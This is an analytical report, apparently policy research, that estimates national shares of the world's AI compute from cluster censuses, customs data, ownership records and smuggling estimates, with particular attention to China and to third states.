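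When the researchers compared countries, they left out 355 of the full list's 825 entries: 113 systems that were still plans, 99 that were too small or otherwise outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might have been spread over several sites and 15 that they doubted existed. In March 2025, about 75% of the computing power in the remaining 470 systems was in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. Epoch AI, which maintains the database, gave the same American and Chinese shares as of May 2025.

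The researchers estimate that they found only 10–20% of the compute that met their definition. One of their checks compares the roughly 1.2 million chips in the dataset with the 9.6 to 13.1 million that public estimates suggest manufacturers had made. Later figures allow another check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100e around the start of 2026, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Working backward at that rate gives 5 to 6 million H100e in March 2025. The census found a little over a million, a share close to the top of the 10–20% range.

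The census's low coverage is a bigger problem because the missing chips aren't spread evenly. The census found between a fifth and a third of Nvidia's H100s, but under 4% of the TPUs that Google designs for itself. It found 43% of the chips that Meta reported owning and none of Apple's. Companies have much less reason to publicize chips they build for their own data centers than big projects by customers who buy their chips. Governments also tend to announce their systems, so the census probably overstates the shares held by countries where public supercomputers make up much of the total. It probably understates the American share because of the missing Google and Amazon chips.

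Pilz and colleagues think the national shares are roughly right anyway, but a single system can change them a lot. Colossus, the xAI cluster in Memphis that was the world's largest in March 2025, held 200,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of the American total and almost a fifth of the census total.

### Satellite images and permits

A data center that draws hundreds of megawatts is visible in satellite images. Analysts use these images to find a site and follow its construction. They estimate its power capacity from the cooling equipment outside and from permits for generators and grid connections, then divide that capacity by the power each chip needs to get an approximate number of chips. This method is good at distinguishing real sites from those that have only been announced, because the images show whether anything has been built.

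Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites in September 2026, according to *AI data centers*. Together they held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, an average of about half a percent each. The largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

The database's 44% coverage is far better than the census achieved, but researchers chose these sites because they are large and documented. A country whose chips are in rented halls of a few megawatts each might have a lot of compute and no site in the database. Images also don't show which chips are inside a building or whether the operator has filled it. The database is therefore useful as a list of the biggest sites, but it isn't a representative sample of sites worldwide.

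### Customs records

Most countries import all their AI chips, so their customs offices record them. In October 2026 Epoch AI released an explorer that uses customs and domestic production data to estimate where the world's chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports the main result, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

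The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, meaning that they mount the processor and its memory in a finished component. The chips leave Taiwan either loose or inside servers, and customs officials in the receiving country record the type of good, its value and usually its origin. An analyst can add up those imports, subtract what the country ships onward and convert the remaining value into a number of chips. Chips that China makes and uses at home don't cross a border, so the analyst has to estimate them from production.

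Converting dollar values into chip counts introduces a good deal of error. At $25,000 a chip, a billion dollars buys 40,000 loose chips, but only about 24,000 in complete servers if a server costs 1.64 times as much as the chips inside it, as Pilz and colleagues assume. The customs codes also don't identify the chip model, and some Nvidia chips are several times faster than others.

The difference between chips and compute is large for China. 商傳媒 reported that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute. If those two figures cover the same period, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere:

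$$\frac{0.10/0.18}{0.90/0.82} \approx 0.51$$

#### Chips in transit

Raw customs codes give a misleading picture of which countries have AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses imports under the international code for processors and controllers as a proxy for AI chip imports. These imports were worth $304 billion in 2023. Hong Kong accounted for 20.2% of them and the United States for only 4.9%, although the United States was building most of the world's AI data centers.

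One reason is that the code covers the processors in phones, cars and washing machines as well as AI chips. Another is that many AI chips reach the United States inside servers, which have a separate code. A third is that Hong Kong is a trading port, and much of what it records as imports soon leaves again.

Mirror data, the separate customs records that an exporting and an importing country keep of the same shipments, can reveal some of this onward trade. In principle, the two records should roughly match. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A map that relied only on Malaysia's records would show $3.2 billion of servers still in Malaysia after they had left.

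Some chips are in transit for months. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so these unused chips amount to about 600,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or about a third of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk's 2026 tally implies were inside China. China's total therefore depends heavily on whether an analyst assigns those chips to Hong Kong, to the mainland or to no one yet.

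### Cloud regions

An older approach classifies countries by the best AI chips available to rent there, regardless of quantity. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) used the catalogs of the largest cloud companies. These companies divide their data centers into regions, each sold as a single location, and publish the types of chip available in each. Countries with chips suited to training advanced models formed the "Compute North". Those with only older chips, better suited to running finished models, formed the "Compute South". Countries with no AI chips for rent from these companies were "Compute Deserts".

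This was a useful first map because the catalogs are public and cover small countries as carefully as large ones. But a region with 500 H100s and a region with 50,000 look the same in a catalog, so the method can't produce a world share. It also leaves out clusters that companies or governments build for themselves, such as Colossus. The categories also depend on the date, so a country that stopped buying chips in 2024 could have moved from the North to the South while keeping every chip it had. The H100 was among the best chips anyone could rent in 2024, but Nvidia has since replaced it twice, most recently with the Rubin generation, which started shipping in 2026 according to Epoch AI.

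### Why the shares differ

The census of clusters and the customs estimate agree closely on the US share, at 75% and 72%. Some of this agreement is accidental, because the 75% is based on 16-bit speed. In H100e, the same census found 850,000 in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the EU. These counts put China's share at 11% at most, and the US share at roughly 80% once other countries are included.

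| Estimate | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, March 2025, 16-bit speed | Reported clusters in operation | About 75% | About 15% |
| Census, March 2025, H100e | The same clusters | About 80% | 10–11% |
| Customs estimate, October 2026 | Compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Customs estimate, first half of 2026 | Compute acquired in those six months | 78% | No separate figure |

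Changing the unit nearly closes the gap between the two estimates for China but opens one for the United States. The census covers clusters that were running in March 2025, including a few from before 2019, while the customs estimate adds up several years of deliveries, some of which went to clusters too small for the census. It is hard to tell how much each difference contributes to the gaps.

Counting chips by owner gives China an even lower share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5% of the world's compute to Chinese companies, a figure that excludes smuggled chips. A writer could cite a reputable source for a Chinese share of 5%, 10% or 15%.

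The 93% figure sometimes given for the United States probably comes from a list of the largest sites, though its origin is unclear. If the customs estimate is even roughly right, China alone has about 10% of all AI compute, so the American share can't be 93%. Epoch AI's satellite database, one such list, began in 2025 with big American campuses before expanding to other countries.

A list of that kind could be 93% American without contradicting the customs estimate. If it covered 44% of the world's compute, its American sites would hold 41% of the world total (0.93 × 44). To reach 72% overall, the United States would need another 31 points, or a little over half of the 56% outside the list. The 93% figure would then fairly describe only the very largest sites, where companies train frontier models. The compute outside the list also matters to a government deciding which states to approach,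 because most other countries' chips would be there.

### Chips missing from the Chinese count

Among large countries, China's AI chips are the hardest to count. Its supercomputer owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022, after earlier announcements had led to American sanctions. Chinese sources often give only a combined total for several campuses, a number of server racks, or a computing speed without the numerical precision needed to interpret it. Owners of smuggled chips also have reason to conceal them. Epoch AI estimates these chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025.

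The census includes about 2% of the Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, 3% of the advanced Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owned and none of Tencent's. It counted no H20s in operation, so it misses all of the roughly 1.5 million in ChinaTalk's count. The researchers knew of 30,000 H20s that probably belonged to the AI developer DeepSeek, but left them out because they weren't sure the chips were in one place.

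Pilz and colleagues still argue that their coverage of China is about as good as their coverage elsewhere. They compared their Chinese total with one from the market research firm IDC and found that theirs was between 10% and 20% of IDC's in every year from 2020 to 2024. Many Chinese entries give a total speed but no chip type, which may be why the total looks better than the chip counts. One problem with the comparison is that the Chinese total in the census grew 3.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, while IDC's grew 1.7-fold. About half of the census's apparent growth therefore came from finding more of the compute that already existed.

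The 10–20% range for coverage also makes the true ratio of American to Chinese compute uncertain. The American clusters in the census had 4.8 times the computing power of the Chinese ones, measured by 16-bit performance. The true ratio would be 9.6 to 1 if the census covered 10% of American compute and 20% of Chinese compute, and 2.4 to 1 if those percentages were reversed. The published shares are accurate only if coverage was equal in both countries. The IDC comparison can't establish that, because the researchers found no equivalent total for the United States.

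Economists tend to treat the Chinese data as a minimum. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) did so when they charted the same database, and they left China out of their chart of planned clusters because too little is known about Chinese plans. The customs estimate is probably better on this point because it includes China's own production and doesn't depend on announcements by Chinese owners, though it still relies on importers telling customs officials the truth.

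### Plans counted as chips

The Epoch AI database that grew out of the census lists both existing and planned clusters, with a column that distinguishes them. Pilz and colleagues removed the planned clusters before comparing countries. At least one published ranking includes them and places the United Arab Emirates second in the world, ahead of China.

The reason is a single entry for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. Epoch AI listed it at about 20 million H100e, with completion in 2030. That is more than the roughly 15 million H100e that existed worldwide at the start of 2026, and nearly twenty times the census total for capacity operating in March 2025.

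The ranking is easy to reproduce. The table adds up 23 of the largest planned clusters in the database as of mid-2025 and compares them with the operating clusters that Pilz and colleagues counted in March 2025.

| Country | Planned, H100e | Operating in March 2025, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.6 million | 850,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | 22.5 million | Part of about 60,000 for all countries outside the US, China and the EU |
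| Saudi Arabia | 7.1 million | Part of the same 60,000 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | Part of the same 60,000 |
| France | 2.4 million | Part of the EU's 50,000 |
| India | 1.1 million | Part of the same 60,000 |
| China | None among these entries | 110,000 |

The figure of 60,000 comes from subtracting the American, Chinese and EU totals from the world total. The American clusters performed 9.1 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If that was 75% of the world total, the total was about 12.1 × 10²⁰. China had 1.9 × 10²⁰ and the EU 0.56 × 10²⁰, which leaves about 0.57 × 10²⁰ for everyone else, equivalent to 58,000 H100s. Because the 75% is rounded, the true remainder might be as high as 90,000. Even if all those chips had been in the UAE, it would have had less computing power than China.

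If only operating clusters are counted, the United States ranked first and China second in March 2025, with no other country close. The UAE, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and others shared the rest. The order below China has probably changed since, as the first Gulf projects have moved from announcement to construction.

The planned column also counts some sites twice, because the database lists successive phases separately and a later phase includes the earlier one. The UAE's 22.5 million H100e includes 20 million for a 5-gigawatt campus and another 2.5 million for a 1-gigawatt phase of the same campus. More than half of the American total is a rumored Meta campus, entered at 20 million H100e, which Epoch AI marks as unlikely. Without that campus, the American plans in this group would come to 16.6 million, and the UAE would rank first in the world.

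China is missing from the planned column because Chinese companies publish less about their plans. It has the second-largest stock of AI compute, so it is unlikely to have no plans to build more. A ranking that includes plans therefore favors the governments that announce the most, especially those of the Gulf states, whose present capacity matters a great deal in judging what they could bargain with.

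### Megawatts as a proxy for chips

Most of these plans don't include a number of chips. The developer announces a power capacity, and analysts convert it. Pilz and colleagues use this formula in the other direction, to estimate power from chips:

$$\text{power} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{rated power per chip} \times 2.03 \times \text{PUE}$$

The factor of 2.03 covers the other equipment in the servers, such as ordinary processors and network switches. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a building's total power divided by the power its computers use, and the extra power goes mostly to cooling. The researchers put it at 1.10 for AI data centers in 2025. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so each one needs about 1,560 watts in all, and a megawatt supports about 640 of them. Colossus is close to this ratio, with 200,000 H100e on roughly 300 megawatts.

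For a site that will open in 2030, the analyst also has to guess how efficient the chips of 2030 will be. At the efficiency of Colossus, the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would hold 3.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million, which it calls very rough, assumes chips six times as efficient. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* forecasts a smaller gain in efficiency, with the leading system of June 2030 having 20 million H100e on 9 gigawatts. At that ratio, the Abu Dhabi campus would hold 11 million.

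The assumption also varies from row to row, mainly with the expected date of completion.

| Planned site | Expected date | Power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance, India | 2027 | 1,000 MW | 1.1 million | 1,100 |
| Fluidstack, France | 2028 | 1,000 MW | 1.3 million | 1,300 |
| South Korea | 2028 | 3,000 MW | 5.1 million | 1,700 |
| Meta, Louisiana | 2030 | 2,260 MW | 5.1 million | 2,300 |
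| Abu Dhabi campus | 2030 | 5,000 MW | 20 million | 4,000 |

By these figures, the Abu Dhabi campus would get about 75% more compute per megawatt than a Meta campus due in the same year. No obvious difference between the two projects explains the gap.

Part of the trouble is that "power" can mean several things. The 2,260 megawatts in Louisiana is the output of three gas turbines planned for the site, not the data center's demand. For the OpenAI campus in Abilene, Texas, the database cites a plan for 2.2 gigawatts of supply, of which 1.8 would reach the computing equipment. Announced chip counts can be even less reliable. The French company Sesterce said it would run 500,000 chips on 600 megawatts, but Epoch AI judged that this wasn't enough power and entered 300,000. The announcement for the Fluidstack campus, also in France, didn't make clear whether its 500,000 chips were single processors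 or packages of two, so the true figure could be twice the one in the table.

Megawatts are still the best evidence available for many sites, and the error is much smaller for existing buildings because the likely chips are already on the market. But a country that runs older or less efficient chips gets less compute from the same electricity, so ranking countries by megawatts places it too high.

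### How quickly a count goes out of date

The amount of AI compute in the world is growing so fast that an accurate map would be wrong within months. The capacity added each quarter, which Epoch AI finds growing about 2.5 times a year, doubles about every nine months:

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 2.5} \approx 9\ \text{months}$$

In 2023, when companies rushed to buy the new H100, quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown in the data isn't statistically significant. It may just be a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin by the end of July 2026.

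Emberson's doubling time of seven months differs from this because it describes the total stock of compute, not the quarterly additions, and averages growth since 2022, including the surge of 2023. If additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total will grow at the same rate. The slower figure is therefore the better guide to both the total and the additions in late 2026.

At a growth rate of 2.5 times a year, the 15 million H100e of early 2026 would have become about 35 million by December. The whole world had 5 to 6 million H100e at the time of the March 2025 census, about a sixth of the December total, and the clusters found in the census amount to about 3% of that total. Applying the 75% and 15% shares to late 2026 assumes that the other 97% is divided among countries in the same way.

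A single site's share of AI compute shrinks just as fast. A campus of 300,000 H100e, the largest in the world in June 2025, held nearly 4% of all AI compute then and would hold less than 1% now.

National shares change more slowly than this because most countries are adding chips at the same time. If the customs estimate of 72% for the United States covers the period up to mid-2026, and the country keeps receiving 78% of new compute, its share will reach about 76% by mid-2027. If China keeps its 10%, the share held by all other countries would fall from 18% to about 14 or 15%.

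That 18% is the share most relevant to offers made to third states. Out of a world total of 35 million H100e, and allowing for the recent shift toward the United States, it comes to about 6 million H100e in late 2026, spread across all the other countries. The amount has been growing even as the share falls, and it would be enough for a dozen frontier training runs if one developer could use it all.

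## Who owns and who uses the chips

American companies own much of the AI compute outside the United States and China, and Chinese developers rent some of it. Most host countries therefore have far less compute when it is counted by owner rather than by location. Counting by user instead of by owner more than doubles China's total but hardly changes the American total, because the leading American developers mostly rent from American companies.

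### Allocating chip sales to owners

Nvidia's accounts don't show where its chips end up, because the company reports revenue by billing location, which can differ from the chips' destination (TrendForce, 2025). Epoch AI instead starts from total sales. It estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied since 2022, converts them to H100e, and divides them among owners using financial filings, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own studies of large data centers. The hardest step is dividing Nvidia's sales, since Google and Amazon keep most of the chips they design.

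The biggest owners are the hyperscalers, the very large data-center companies. Epoch AI finds that the five American ones (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

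Converting these shares into amounts requires a world total, and Epoch AI has raised its estimate of that total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, while an earlier release said only that they were above 15 million. If compute then grew 2.5 times a year, the world would have about 46 million H100e by December 2026, rather than the 35 million implied by the older figure.

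On the larger base, the five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million. All other owners together had under 5 million. They include xAI, the cloud company CoreWeave and many other American firms, so the companies and governments of third states owned only part of that 5 million.

The 71% American share is probably more reliable than the figures for single companies. If Epoch AI has credited Microsoft with chips that went to Oracle, that share stays the same. The Chinese figure is less reliable because it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI also warns that its coverage is weaker before 2023, though those years matter less as the total grows.

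### What the leading developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Google owns a very large number of chips, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only some of them. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of what five leading developers used for research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
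|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges depend mostly on what each company discloses. OpenAI has published the power capacity of its data centers, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts that into a number of chips. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how those companies divide their chips among frontier models, cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

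The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Dividing by the 20 million sold would understate their share, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The five developers would then have used 38% of the operating total in the first case and 51% in the second. Epoch AI guesses that they used less than half.

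So a lot of compute was used for other things, and its owners could in principle rent it to a frontier developer. Owners already make such deals quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from xAI, a direct competitor. The chips stayed in Memphis and xAI still owned them, but Anthropic got the use of about half the compute xAI had a few months earlier.

That spare compute may not last. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute keeps growing that much faster than the world's. They hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five ($0.2 \times (4/3)^{5} \approx 0.84$). This is not a forecast, since it assumes that customers will keep paying for the expansion, but it means that a state's idle or lightly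 used chips could become scarcer and more valuable to the leading developers.

All five developers are American, and the estimates don't cover users in other countries. There are no comparable figures for how much compute those countries' AI companies use, except in China, where researchers have tried to estimate it from other evidence.

### Three levels of control

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú (2025) consider three ways in which a state might control compute. They ask how much AI compute is on the state's territory, which countries' companies own the data centers, and which countries' companies supply the chips. To answer, they extended their 2024 census of cloud regions to nine providers: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

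ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions offered AI chips. The United States had 26 of these, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

| Test | Which states pass |
|---|---|
| AI chips on the state's territory | 33, of which 24 have chips suited to training |
| A domestic company runs the data center | The United States, China and a handful of European states |
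| A domestic company supplies the chips | The United States and China |

European providers ran only six of the 132 AI regions, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, so at most eight states pass the ownership test. The supply test is harder to pass, because American chip companies account for more than 95% of AI accelerators, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. Even the United States passes it only for design, since most of those chips are made in Taiwan.

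American companies ran 87 of the AI regions. Only 26 regions were in the United States, so at least 61 of the 87 were in other countries. Chinese companies ran 39 regions, at least 17 of them outside China.

These counts don't measure shares of compute. Chinese companies ran 30% of the AI regions but owned only about 5% of the world's compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. The counts include only nine providers, which represent about 70% of the public cloud market, so a national champion that has built its own cluster in India or the Gulf wouldn't help its country pass the ownership test. The number of states that pass is therefore probably too low, but how much too low depends on how large a cluster must be for owning it to matter.

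Richardson and colleagues surveyed more widely, covering projects in 123 countries. Among projects reported to involve AI, American companies operated 56% by investment value and Chinese companies almost nothing, although the researchers expect public sources to undercount the Chinese share. They could not identify the operators for a quarter of the value. The American share is therefore between 56%, if none of the unknown operators is American, and 81%, if all are.

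These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much compute third states' companies control. If 18% of the world's compute is outside the United States and China, and non-American operators run between 19% and 44% of it, they run 3–8% of the world total, or 0.7 to 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. The estimate is shaky because it applies shares of planned and existing investment from 2024 to chips that arrived later, and because the data predate the largest Gulf projects. Even so, the upper figure is less than half of the 3.6 million H100e that the same countries would have if compute were counted by location.

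Richardson and colleagues also estimate how far American law might reach. They start from a figure of 54% for worldwide data center capacity in the United States and add the American-operated part of the rest:

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

The 54% figure covers data centers of all kinds. The customs estimate for AI compute is 72%. Adding 56% of the 18% in third states, or about 10 percentage points, brings the total to about 82%.

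### What the host and the owner's home state can do

A host state can admit inspectors, refuse permits or close a site, and it can also tax the site, limit its electricity or take the chips. Customary international law lets a state expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if it doesn't discriminate and pays compensation, and many investment treaties let the owner sue over the amount. A state that took the chips would have working machines, but it would still need engineers, software support and eventually replacement chips, and it would deter future investors.

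Host governments mostly use gentler powers. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, and aims to keep foreign providers away from sensitive government and industrial work. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for American AI chips leaving the country. In October 2026 it intercepted servers worth $12.2 million on suspicion that they violated export controls, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports. But Malaysia doesn't license imports of AI chips or require data centers to identify their customers, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). A government can't easily promise to withhold compute from a user it hasn't identified, although Malaysia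 could start requiring data centers to disclose their customers.

The owner's home state can't send officers into a foreign data center without the host's permission, but it can fine or prosecute the company at home, which is often enough to make it comply. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US company must hand over data it controls when it receives a valid legal order, even if the data is in another country. Ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute* reports that Microsoft France told the French Senate in June 2025 that it couldn't guarantee that it would keep data stored in France from the American authorities. Richardson and colleagues note that China has similar laws for its own companies.

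Washington can also regulate chips regardless of who owns the data center, because American export law follows the technology. It can bind a Malaysian company that owns Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that uses this power. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers now need a license for any data center anywhere that serves companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, above a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H100e, hundreds of times less than would matter for frontier training. The rule exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media.

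It also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a license. If that continues, American companies will own more of the compute in these five countries. The license requirement applies to Thailand despite its defense treaty and to Singapore despite its membership of Pax Silica.

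The threat of such a rule affected financing before the rule came out. Three days earlier, bankers told Teoh that lenders had paused about half of the financing deals for planned data centers in Malaysia until Washington's intentions became clear. No Malaysian authority had ordered the pause. Malaysia has legal authority over the sites, but it can't fill them with chips without American consent.

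After the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. A state that accepts limits on AI in return for model access would therefore want some assurance that the access will last.

### China's compute, part by part

Host, owner and user totals differ most for China. Its companies hold chips they bought legally, chips from Chinese manufacturers, chips that entered the country in breach of American controls, and contracts for chips in other countries. Some of the chips in other countries belong to foreign companies, so an analyst who adds them to China's total has to subtract them from another country's.

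#### Legal imports and domestic chips

Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% covers Huawei chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that mainland companies bought openly. That is slightly more than 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also says that 300,000 H100e would be about a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply, which implies a total of about 1.2 million. A middle value of 1.1 million is accurate enough for what follows.

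The H20s account for about 220,000 of it. By the end of 2025 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's rated computing power, partly because official Nvidia sales had stopped. Washington began allowing sales of the stronger H200 in December 2025, but Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 had reached the mainland by November 2026. Another 600,000 are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, and their arrival would raise this part of the total by more than half.

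#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods to reach this estimate.

One estimate starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100e went missing or were diverted. The researchers lower this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raise it for undiscovered cases, which gives a median of 530,000. The other estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling such chips isn't illegal and journalists can talk to the sellers. Multiplying the likely number of sellers by their likely sales volumes, and allowing for deals outside this market, gives about 700,000. The final figure averages simulated draws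 from both estimates.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI thinks investigators and reporters have found between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a median of 25%. If they had confirmed 100,000 H100e, the true total would be 1 million at a 10% detection rate and 125,000 at 80%. Nobody has a good way to measure what investigators missed, and Epoch AI based its assumption partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

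Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude, but they are not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk built on that work to reach 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch AI's market estimate also draws on it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be. Much of the remaining difference arises because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were recent, faster models.

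*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. At the H100's ratio of 640 H100e per megawatt, this would be about 960,000 H100e, or more if many of the chips were newer. The figure is within Epoch AI's range and may include shipments from 2026.

Directly documented shipments make up only a tiny part of these totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 540 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS considers its count almost certainly too low.

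A single disputed case can also change the documented total. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia's audit found about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100e in its list of allegations, well over a third of the list's total. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia and Megaspeed are right, the documented total falls to about 170,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median would fall by less, because its model allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

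#### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs records offer evidence that doesn't depend on informants or prosecutors. Suppose that the whole $3.2 billion gap Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade in 2024–25 was AI servers, at $25,000 a chip and 1.64 times that once the rest of the server is included:

$$\frac{\$3.2\ \text{billion}}{\$25{,}000 \times 1.64} \approx 78{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

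If the chips in Malaysia's gap were all H100s, they would amount to 78,000 H100e. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. In the largest American prosecution, servers worth $2.5 billion correspond to about 141,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list, and at that ratio the gap would be about 180,000 H100e. Malaysia's gap could account for 12–27% of the 660,000 H100e.

However, two countries' records can disagree for innocent reasons. The most important is probably that China attributes an import to the country where the goods were made, while an exporter normally reports the last destination it knows of. If a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore, who resells it to Shanghai, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. Both entries are correct, and the trade may be legal.

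Customs officers in the two countries may also classify the same machine differently, such as a server in one and computer parts in the other. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone can be missing from the export figures. A shipment that leaves in late December is recorded as an import the next year, but that matters little over two years. Import values, unlike export values, usually include freight and insurance, but if these made up 5% of the $3.8 billion of imports that China recorded, they would explain only $0.2 billion. Many servers contain no restricted chips.

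We can test some of these explanations. If the servers were re-exported through Singapore or Hong Kong, Malaysia's records should show unusually large server exports to those places. If they were classified differently, a matching surplus should appear under another code. A gap that predates the American controls would suggest ordinary accounting differences. It would be harder to explain innocently if it opened soon after the controls and involved servers with a very high value per kilogram.

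The gap isn't an upper limit either, since it leaves out servers that China recorded under another code or country of origin. It is best treated as a reason to look further. Even if all of it was smuggling, most of Malaysia's chips stayed in the country or went elsewhere. TrendForce relayed that Malaysia imported $5.3 billion of GPUs in a single quarter of 2025, more than the two-year gap.

#### Chips rented abroad

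Chinese companies can rent chips without bringing them into China. Until the November 2026 rule, this was generally legal under American law as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. ChinaTalk estimates this rented compute at about a million H100e in 2026. This may be the least certain part of the total because the contracts are private.

Malaysia gives some idea of whether a million H100e is plausible. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to Teoh. If all 700 megawatts ran H100s, that would be about 450,000 H100e. Some of that capacity surely does ordinary computing, which lowers the number, but the newest chips would raise it. So Malaysia alone might supply a few hundred thousand H100e, and the rest of the million would have to come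 from other countries. Nvidia says its cloud partners may provide no more than 49% of their services to Chinese customers, a cap that would allow totals of this size.

#### The total

The parts come from different sources and slightly different dates, but they fit together reasonably well.

| What the total includes | H100e | Share of about 20 million worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips, end of 2025 | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
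| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.8 million | 9% |
| The same plus chips rented abroad, as of 2026 | 2.8 million | 14% |

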